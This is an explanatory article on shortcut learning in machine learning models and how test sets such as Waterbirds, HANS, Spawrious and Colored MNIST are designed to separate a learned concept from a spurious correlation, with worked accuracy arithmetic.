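# Testing Whether a Model Learned the Concept or a Shortcut: How Evaluation Sets Are Designed to Tell

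## What is a shortcut, and why does an ordinary test miss it?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model bases its answers on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on. Such a model scores high on the usual kind of test, so researchers who want to know whether a model has learned the concept or a shortcut have to build test sets in which the two lead to different answers. Psychologists faced the same problem with animals long before computers existed.

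Around 1904, a German schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that seemed to read, count and do sums, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for tricks and found none. That left two explanations. Either Hans knew arithmetic, or he was picking up the answer from whoever asked the question. In both cases he would tap correctly at an exhibition, where the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so more exhibitions could not have shown which explanation was right.

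The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), describes how he changed the conditions until the two predictions differed. He first made sure that nobody present knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the result.

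The next tests checked whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Von Osten's own blinders were smaller, and in 39 of 108 tests with them nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. He answered correctly in 72% of those 39 tests, so anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that he did not need to see.

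The cue turned out to be a tiny movement. Questioners leaned forward to watch the hoof and unknowingly jerked their heads up when the count was right. Pfungst then gave the cue at a wrong number. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. Twenty-six such tests had similar results.

Much of the vocabulary for the same problem in neural networks comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same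 layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use location.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The people who set the task decide that shape is the correct rule, and nothing in the pictures marks it as correct. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. They also note that a convolutional network would not have taken the location shortcut, because its architecture makes location hard to use. Whether a model takes a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

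The *training set* is the collection of labelled examples from which a model learns, and the *test set* is a separate collection on which its developers score it. A *distribution* is the process that generates such a collection and determines how often each kind of example appears. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to base its answer on, which is shape in the stars and moons example. A *shortcut feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it, here location. The *training correlation* is the share of training examples in which the shortcut feature points to the correct label, here 100%.

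Developers normally split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set. The result is an *in-distribution test*, meaning that both sets come from the same distribution. Such a test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its training examples, but much worse at catching a shortcut, because the random split leaves the correlation the shortcut relies on in both sets.

### The grid of label and shortcut

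With two labels and a shortcut feature that takes two values, every example falls into one of four cells. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this form called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds. The model classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background is the shortcut feature, and it matches the bird's type in 95% of training examples.

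| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | aligned (95% of waterbirds in training) | conflicting (5%) |
| Landbird | conflicting (5%) | aligned (95%) |

In an *aligned example*, the shortcut feature points to the correct label, and in a *conflicting example*, it points to a wrong one. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses similar terms, "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" samples.

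Designing a test set then means deciding how many examples go into each cell. An in-distribution test keeps the training proportions. A *balanced test set* puts the same number of examples in each of the four cells, so the background carries no information about the bird. An *inverted test set* reverses the training correlation, so most of its waterbirds appear on land.

Suppose a model has accuracy *A* on aligned examples and *C* on conflicting ones, and a share *q* of the test set is aligned. Its score is

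accuracy = *qA* + (1 − *q*)*C*.

A classifier that looks only at the background has *A* = 1 and *C* = 0, so its score is *q*. A perfect classifier of birds has *A* = *C* = 1 and scores 100% whatever *q* is. The table also includes a more realistic classifier that looks only at the bird but gets 6% of birds wrong in every cell.

| Classifier | In-distribution (*q* = 0.95) | Balanced (*q* = 0.5) | Inverted (*q* = 0.05) |
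|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Bird only, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird only, 6% errors | 94% | 94% | 94% |

On the in-distribution test, the classifier that ignores the bird scores only five points below the one that identifies birds perfectly. It also scores above the imperfect bird classifier, so a developer who chose between those two by this score would pick the wrong one. This happens because the formula gives performance on conflicting examples a weight of 1 − *q*, which is one twentieth here and would be one hundredth at a training correlation of 99%. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because it would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

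Scoring the cells separately does help, and researchers commonly report two figures based on those scores. The *reliance gap* is *A* − *C*, accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting ones. It is 100 points for the background classifier and zero for the other two. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any cell, which is 0%, 100% and 94% for the three classifiers in the table.

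In principle a developer could compute both from an ordinary test set, but it often has too few conflicting examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, and Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few pictures to measure accurately. If the shortcut matches the label in 100% of the training data, there are no conflicting examples, and someone has to find or make them.

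Their results show that a network can have high average accuracy and still do badly in one cell. *Standard training* minimises the average error over all examples (papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). A network they trained this way on Waterbirds averaged 97.3% when they weighted the cells as in the training data, but scored 60.0% in its worst cell. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and sex was the shortcut feature, the average was 94.8% and the worst cell 41.1%. The same networks were almost perfect in every cell of the *training* data because they had fitted the rare exceptions too, so the low accuracy showed up only on unseen examples. The 60.0% on Waterbirds is also well above the zero that a rule using only the background would score in that cell, since a real model can use both features at once.

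A model may not exploit a correlation even when it is strong in the training data. Nam and colleagues gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test set, against 96.4% for one trained on images without the correlation. (A rule based on colour alone would get 10% there, because only one image in ten has the colour assigned to its digit. The 50% in the table above is for tasks with two labels.) When they trained the network to name the colour instead, with the digit as the accompanying feature, it scored 99.97%. They argue that a correlation does harm only when the accompanying feature is easier to learn than the intended one, which has to be measured on the model.

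### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The standard real example is detecting a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on X-rays. A pneumothorax occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that relies on the drain has learned to recognise patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and treated.

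Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem by reviewing the errors of an existing network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no drain, and he then marked the test cases for drains. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

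The overall figure looked respectable because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had already been treated with a drain. Those patients need the model least, since a treated collapsed lung is usually benign. The model did worst on untreated patients, who can die if the diagnosis is missed.

Other groups have found the same weakness. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance falls on both the NIH images and a second collection, CheXpert, when images with drains are left out. Drains can also distort other comparisons. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the difference in performance between male and female patients was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. However, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* concludes that a network with much broader training can maintain its performance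 across several clinically important subgroups of pneumothorax.

The 2019 comparison leaves some doubt about the cause, since patients with and without a drain may differ in other ways, such as how visible the collapse is. It also covers only one row of the grid, the patients with a collapsed lung. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested all four cells. In their CheXpert training data, 75% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other images had none, while the test images were split evenly among the cells. A network with standard training reached an AUC of 0.995 on aligned images and 0.226 on conflicting ones. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network tended to rank patients backwards. About three times in four, it scored a patient with a drain and no collapse higher than a patient with a collapse and no drain.

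That result is striking for a training correlation of only 75%, but I would like to see it repeated on more than 100 test images.

The drain labels came from another classifier, and Kina and Petersen kept only the images it labelled with high confidence, which may have favoured conspicuous drains. The network had also learned something about the disease itself. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, the AUC was about 0.73 on both aligned and conflicting images.

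How one divides the grid also matters. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer medical model on the NIH images and found an AUC of 0.840 among patients with a drain and 0.812 among patients without one. This small gap of 0.028 measures something different from the 2019 figures, and it does not rule out reliance on the drain. Everyone within each group has the same drain status, so a model that looked only at the drain would score 0.5 in both groups, with a gap of zero. The two scores show that the model can detect signs of collapse when the drain gives no help, but not how it ranks a patient with a drain and a healthy lung against an untreated patient with a collapsed lung.

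The labels were also unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the images by eye and found that three labeled "no drain" contained a drain. Each such error puts an image in the wrong cell of the grid.

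## How is a test set built to break a known correlation?

An ordinary test set has too few examples where the shortcut and the concept lead to different answers, so a researcher who suspects a shortcut has to get more of them. Sometimes the researcher can get them from existing data by splitting it differently or selecting examples with a particular attribute. Otherwise, someone has to make new ones by filling in sentence templates, pasting pictures together or running an image generator. Natural examples are realistic, but the ones that break the correlation may be unusual in other ways too. Artificial examples give the designer more control over what varies, but the main risk is that they introduce oddities of their own.

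### Searching existing data

The easiest method is to re-split data that already have labels. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures, uses a split in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

Sagawa and colleagues re-split the MultiNLI (MNLI) dataset for a simpler reason: they needed enough rare examples to score. MNLI tests natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words like "never" and "nothing", so a negation word predicts the label "contradiction".

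MNLI's official test set is available only through an online leaderboard, so outside researchers can't compute the accuracy in each cell of the grid. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data and randomly split it into 50% for training, 20% for tuning and 30% for testing. The rarest cell, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so the test set should have about 900. The random split preserves the correlation, but 900 examples are enough to measure accuracy in that cell separately.

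Re-splitting a dataset cannot add a combination that nobody collected. It also changes the training data, because each conflicting example placed in the test set is no longer available for training.

Selecting by attribute requires knowing which examples have the shortcut feature, and most collections don't label it. Zheng, Ye and Zhang automated the labelling in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, which studies classifiers that learn new classes from a handful of labelled images. An image-captioning model describes every image, and a program takes the nouns and adjectives as the image's attributes. The program then picks an attribute for each class, such as water for lions, and chooses training images so that every lion appears with water and no other class does. For the test, it chooses lions without water, preferably with an attribute that accompanied another class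 in training. Among those, it takes the images with the fewest other common attributes, so that the classifier has less chance to use a different shortcut.

On miniImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, accuracy on the worst class was 15 points lower on these tests than on random ones. This figure is an average over ten training methods, with five classes and five training images per class. Removing the class's own attribute accounted for about 5 points of the drop, and adding an attribute of another class accounted for most of the rest.

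The captions are the weak point. On bird photographs, 70% of the captioning model's attributes were right when Zheng and colleagues treated a second captioning model's output as the truth, and 59% of the second model's were right when they did the reverse. Switching captioning models hardly changed the ranking of the ten methods, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, so the captions are good enough for comparing classifiers. I trust the size of any single drop less, because every captioning error can put an image in the wrong cell.

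### Writing examples from templates: HANS

The best-known template test is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built for models trained on MNLI and presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that such models judged entailment by comparing the words of the two sentences, and they stated this as three rules. Each rule in the table labels as entailment a hypothesis that does not follow from the premise.

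| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | MNLI examples that support the rule | MNLI examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a sentence implies anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
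| Constituent: a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, so the lexical overlap counts include the other two rows. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer in 89% of the training examples where it applies, and the narrower rules do so in about 95% of theirs. The whole MNLI training set has 392,702 examples, so a random test set of 10,000 would contain about seven that contradict the lexical overlap rule, far too few to noticeably affect the score.

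Even the 261 contradicting examples may not stop a model from learning the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation for those and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. The templates are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. A program filled the slots to produce 1,000 examples per template, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. To keep the heuristics separate, they made sure that no lexical overlap example also fitted the narrower subsequence or constituent heuristics, and that no subsequence example also fitted the constituent heuristic.

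Templates also let them rule out other explanations for a right or wrong answer. A model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books do not read, so they chose nouns and verbs that make sense together whichever noun comes first. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model might miss this if "believed" always took a noun as its object in the training data. So they used only verbs that appear in the MNLI training set at least 50 times in each construction the example needs.

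The study tested four models of different designs. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence and one used a grammatical parse of the sentence. The fourth was BERT, a leading language model of the time, which was trained on a large body of text before it was trained on MNLI. The four models scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's own test set.

On the HANS examples where the heuristic gives the right answer, the models scored between 93% and 100%. Where it gives the wrong answer, they scored between 1% and 16%, while guessing would score 50%. Nine of those twelve scores (four models on three heuristics) were under 10%. BERT's reliance gap on lexical overlap was 79 points.

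BERT got 39% of the conflicting examples with "and" right ("The doctor saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply "The presidents saw the tourists"), but none of those that swap subject and object. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model probably had the information, but that training on MNLI had done little to make the model use it.

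One experiment added 30,000 examples to the training data, increasing it by about 8%. The new examples came from the same templates as HANS, but none appeared in HANS itself. After training on this data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and the model that reads words in sequence scored 99% on one part and 100% on the other five. The model that ignores word order still failed most of the conflicting lexical overlap examples, as one would expect.

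A perfect score after such training could mean the model has only memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT did well on several of the templates it had not seen. But its accuracy on valid inferences from passive sentences, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists", fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The added data still included passive sentences labelled "non-entailment", and BERT had probably learned to reject every passive.

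They also tested BERT on a separate set of sentences that compare two things and differ from HANS in grammar and vocabulary. On the conflicting sentences, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short ones, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS is therefore much less informative about a model that has trained on its templates.

### How later models do on HANS

The 2019 results are old, but BERT still does badly when retrained. *UNMASK* (2026) reports accuracy of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the conflicting examples for the three heuristics. The lexical overlap figure had a standard deviation of almost ten percentage points across three training runs, so a result from a single run is unreliable.

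Large language models can do the task from instructions alone, without training on MNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several of these models on samples from HANS. The table compares four of them with the original BERT result.

| Model | Heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
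| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 96–100% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 78–89% | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 49–58% | 96% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 96–97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4 had largely overcome the lexical overlap heuristic but still made errors on the other two. Mistral's scores look odd because it did better on examples where the heuristics fail than on examples where they work.

The reason is probably that every HANS example fits one of the heuristics, so the shortcut always predicts "entailment" and the two halves of the test differ only in the correct label. A model that tends to answer "non-entailment" will do well on the conflicting half and badly on the aligned half, whether or not it relies on word overlap. A model that tends to answer "entailment" will show the same pattern as the 2019 models. Those models cannot have answered "entailment" to everything, or they would have scored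 about a third on MNLI, but HANS alone would not have ruled this out.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) shows that a higher score on HANS can be mistaken for better understanding. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS from the sentences alone and 87% when the prompt also included a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning. But the same addition lowered its score on MNLI from 91% to 75%. The added material had exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model answer "no" more often.

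The examples included in the prompt can also change the result. When Yuan and colleagues added three worked examples from MNLI, the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy on conflicting examples fell from 35–54% to 2–4%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that examples helped the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a great deal. The studies used different kinds of model, but the source of the examples may also explain part of the disagreement. Madaan and colleagues appear to have taken theirs from each benchmark's own data. An example from HANS can show that overlap is not enough to establish entailment, whereas one from MNLI rarely will.

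GPT-4o is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so its 82% is a poor guide to what they would score. Developers seldom publish such figures. Madaan and colleagues note that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to report any benchmark of this kind. Very small models can still score close to chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52% for Gemma 3 1B.

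### Pasting pictures together: Waterbirds

With pictures, a designer can break a correlation by putting the object against a different background. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and exact outline. They counted seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They then used the outlines to paste the birds onto photographs of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. Colored MNIST does something similar by changing the colours of handwritten digits.

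The 56 waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbirds in the training set. That puts the other groups at roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on land and half on water. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), so it should contain more than 600 waterbirds on land. The designers could make as many of these images as they had waterbirds for, but with their celebrity photographs they could use only the rare combinations that already existed.

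Pasting lets the designer assign the background, so it has no link to the bird's pose or to the light in the original photograph, as it might in nature. The pictures look artificial, but the pasting is the same in all four cells and in both training and test, so it should not by itself produce a gap in scores. It does make the scores a weaker guide to performance on real photographs.

Waterbirds is still in common use and has several known faults, including an error in its labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces the error to the original script, which searched for the names of waterbirds anywhere within a species name. "Tern" is part of "Western", so the script labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. They are two of the 45 species labelled that way. A network trained on Waterbirds can learn them as exceptions because the training labels contain the same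 error. A general-purpose model not trained on Waterbirds would lose marks for classifying them correctly.

About 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, according to earlier work cited in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). Many of these errors may not affect Waterbirds, since mistaking one kind of gull for another leaves the label "waterbird" unchanged. Copies of Waterbirds can differ slightly, because researchers who rebuild it with another random seed get different pairings of birds and backgrounds.

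The test set is only partly balanced. Fewer than a quarter of the birds are waterbirds, so a model that always answered "landbird" would be right about 77% of the time overall while scoring zero in two of the four cells. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) cite work showing that just balancing the two bird types during training removes most of the difficulty. They also point out that the best training methods already reached 90.5% accuracy in the worst cell, which leaves little room to tell better methods apart.

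Training settings also make a large difference. With standard training, the network that went through the data 300 times scored 60.0% in its worst cell, while one that stopped after a single pass scored 6.7%. Researchers usually choose such settings using a validation set, and the Waterbirds validation set is balanced like the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a developer would normally have only a skewed validation set, which makes tuning for the worst cell harder.

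Some researchers use a harsher version in which, as *AIM* (2025) describes it, the background matches the bird in 100% of the training images.

### Generating pictures: Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues wanted a harder test with more realistic pictures and more than two classes. They chose six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow) and four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador), because breeds look more alike than most categories.

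A program randomly filled slots in a prompt for the breed, fur colour, pose, location and time of day. Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, generated an image from each prompt. It sometimes left out the dog, so a second model captioned every image and the program kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". This produced 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background in each dataset.

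In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background in training. In one variant, bulldogs appear in the desert, labradors on dirt, dachshunds in the jungle and corgis in snow. These pairings hold for 97% of the images in one part of the training set and 87% in another, and the remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. The two percentages were chosen to differ because some training methods work by finding correlations that change between parts of the data. In the test set, bulldogs and labradors swap backgrounds, and so do dachshunds and corgis. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong.

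The *many-to-many* version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds. For example, in training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only in the desert and the mountains, while labradors and corgis appear only on dirt and in the jungle. The background doesn't distinguish a bulldog from a dachshund, but it rules out the other two breeds. A model could therefore use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds and the dog's shape to decide between them. The test set swaps the two groups' backgrounds, so a model using this strategy gets every image wrong, even though it relies partly on the dog's shape.

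A small standard network scored between 47% and 73% across the versions, which come in three levels of difficulty. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero, so the network had also learned a good deal about the dogs.

An image generator can easily fill any cell of the grid, including combinations that would be hard to photograph, but the labels come from the prompt. Finding the word "dog" in an image's caption confirms that there is a dog, but not that it is a corgi. The captioning model was also the one that Zheng and colleagues used, with the error rates described above. The image generator may also have correlations of its own. If it drew labradors differently in snow, breed and background would no longer vary independently, and a keyword check would not catch the problem.

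### A checklist for building a test

1. Name the rival rule. It should be precise enough that a program could work out its answer to every example, as with the three HANS heuristics. It also helps to count how often the rule is right in the training data, since a model has little reason to learn a rule that seldom works.

2. Make the rival rule predict a different answer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, give a very small example. They trained a language model on number problems such as 15 and 19 giving 17, which fits both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". A test problem with 17 and 5 separates the rules, because the answers are 19 and 3. After ordinary training, 65.3% of the model's answers followed the first-number rule and 34.7% followed the second-number rule. The figures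 add up to 100%, so every answer revealed which rule the model had used. Most tests are less tidy, and it is worth including examples where the rival rule is right, since a model that fails those too has some other problem.

3. Hold everything else fixed. When *Inference Dynamics* (2026) changes the background of a Waterbirds image, it leaves the bird's pixels alone and takes the new background from the same part of the data, so test images do not receive scenery from the training set. Editing may itself disturb a model, and *Peel, Don't Whack* therefore includes edits that should not matter, such as flipping the picture or slightly changing its colours. If those change the model's answers as often as a new background does, the background is not the explanation.

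4. Check that people can still do the task. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowd workers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97%. Crowd workers in another study had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well. (The 76% also excludes 105 of the 200 workers, who had failed at least one very easy control question.) But the remaining workers did about equally well whether the heuristics were right or wrong, at 75% and 77%. If the conflicting sentences had simply been harder to understand, their accuracy should have dropped there, as the models' did.

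## What does accuracy on an inverted test set measure?

An inverted test set reverses the training correlation between the shortcut and the label, so a model that relies on the shortcut should do badly on it. Accuracy on the set depends on both how much the model relies on the shortcut and how well it does the task, and accuracy alone can't separate the two, but researchers often read it as a measure of reliance. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), for example, reverses the link between colour and label in a test on handwritten digits to assess whether the model relies on colour.

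The formula from the first section, *qA* + (1 − *q*)*C*, shows why. With *q* again as the share of aligned examples, and *A* and *C* as accuracy on aligned and conflicting ones, it is the same as

accuracy = *C* + *q*(*A* − *C*).

As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the score changes linearly from *C* to *A*, with a slope equal to the reliance gap, *A* − *C*. The score on an inverted test set with *q* = 0.1 therefore mostly reflects accuracy on conflicting examples.

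Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, state the general principle that a model's average error on a mixture of two distributions is the average of its errors on each, weighted by their shares of the mixture. This requires a fixed model, aligned examples of the same kind in both test sets, and a measure that averages over single examples. AUC is computed from pairs of images, some of which contain one aligned and one conflicting image, so it generally doesn't change linearly with *q*.

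### Three models with almost the same balanced score

The table shows three invented models. The first tends to follow the shortcut, the second tends to go against it, and the third does equally well on aligned and conflicting examples.

| Model | *A* | *C* | Reliance gap | In-distribution (*q* = 0.9) | Balanced (*q* = 0.5) | Inverted (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut | 95% | 60% | +35 | 91.5% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
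| Goes against the shortcut | 60% | 95% | −35 | 63.5% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| Even | 78% | 78% | 0 | 78% | 78% | 78% |

On the inverted test, the model that goes against the shortcut scores highest, 13.5 points above the even model, although its answers depend on the shortcut as much as those of the lowest-scoring model. The in-distribution test is misleading in the opposite direction, because it favors the model that follows the shortcut. On the balanced test, the three models score within half a point of each other. With 10,000 test examples, each score has a random error of about 0.4 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

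Scoring the aligned and conflicting examples separately is enough to tell the models apart. If nobody has labelled the shortcut feature in each example, two test sets with known, different values of *q* are also enough, because two points determine a line. For the model that follows the shortcut, the score falls by 28 points when *q* falls by 0.8, so the reliance gap is 28 / 0.8 = 35 points. For a fixed model, more test sets only check that the relationship is linear. The lowest score over all possible mixtures is always at one end of the line, so it is the smaller of *A* and *C*.

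### How Colored MNIST works

The best-known inverted test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made from a standard collection of handwritten digits. It differs from the ten-colour version that Nam and colleagues used, since it has only two labels and two colours, and it has deliberate errors in the labels. The construction has three steps:

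1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and the label 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label of each image with a probability of 25%. The flipped label then counts as the correct one, in the test set as well as in training.
3. Colour the image red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with a fixed probability. This is 20% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

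Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

The flips in the second step are random, so a digit's shape gives no information about which labels were flipped. A model that reads every digit perfectly will be right on the 75% of images with unflipped labels and wrong on the rest, and no rule that uses only shape can be expected to do better. The accuracy of a rule that follows colour equals the share of images whose colour agrees with the label, and a rule that reverses colour is right on the remaining images.

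| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Balanced set | Inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, read perfectly | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Reverse colour | 20% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The label errors make colour the better predictor in training, with an average accuracy of 85% against 75% for shape. Combining the two is no more accurate than using colour alone. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of the training images, and colour is right in about two thirds of those cases. In the other images they indicate the same label, so using shape would not change the prediction. A model that minimises its average training error should therefore ignore shape completely, so a network that does this has met the objective of standard training.

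The same arithmetic gives the highest expected accuracy on the test set. Shape and colour disagree in 70% of the test images, and shape is right in nearly all of those (67.5% of the whole set). They agree in the other 30%, but both are usually wrong there, so the opposite answer is right in 22.5% of the whole set. The best rule is therefore to always predict the opposite of the label that colour suggests. This scores 90%, and using the digit's shape as well does not improve it.

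### What trained networks score

With standard training, Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for image features for which the same classifier is best in every training set. Colour fails this condition because the best classifier gives it more weight where it matches the label 90% of the time than where it matches 80% of the time. IRM scored 70.8% on the training sets and 66.9% on the test set.

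A third network received the images in greyscale, so it could not use colour. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. This control shows how well a network of this kind recognises the digits, and it is a better standard for IRM than the theoretical 75%. IRM scored 6 points lower than the control on the test.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds the opposite control, a network that receives only the colour. It also includes versions of the data in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is not, so a model that relies on the digit is taking the shortcut.

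The published scores allow a rough estimate of the reliance gap. The average *q* is 0.85 in the training sets and 0.10 in the test set, a difference of 0.75. Dividing IRM's 3.9-point drop in score by this difference gives a gap of about 5 points, though its test score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Arjovsky and colleagues also found from the IRM network's outputs that the network was not perfectly invariant. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.7 points for the greyscale network, whose true gap must be zero.

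For standard training, the calculation gives a gap of 94 points and an impossible accuracy of 101% on aligned images. The 87.4% is a score on the training images, and since no general rule can be expected to exceed 85% on those, the network had probably memorised some of them. The method requires both scores to come from unseen images.

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) provide such scores in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. They tested networks on eleven versions of Colored MNIST, from one in which colour always agrees with the label to one in which it never does. The table shows the scores for seven of these versions and the straight line the formula predicts from the two ends.

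| Share of images whose colour agrees with the label | 100% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.5 | 88.5 | 70.6 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Straight line between its two ends | 97.5 | 88.5 | 70.5 | 52.6 | 34.6 | 16.6 | 7.6 |
| IRM | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 69.4 |
| Method that adapts to the test images | 100.0 | 90.5 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 88.7 | 98.9 |

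The network with standard training stays within half a point of the line, and its reliance gap is 90 points. IRM's gap is about 1 point. The last row doesn't form a line, because that method changes the model for each test set.

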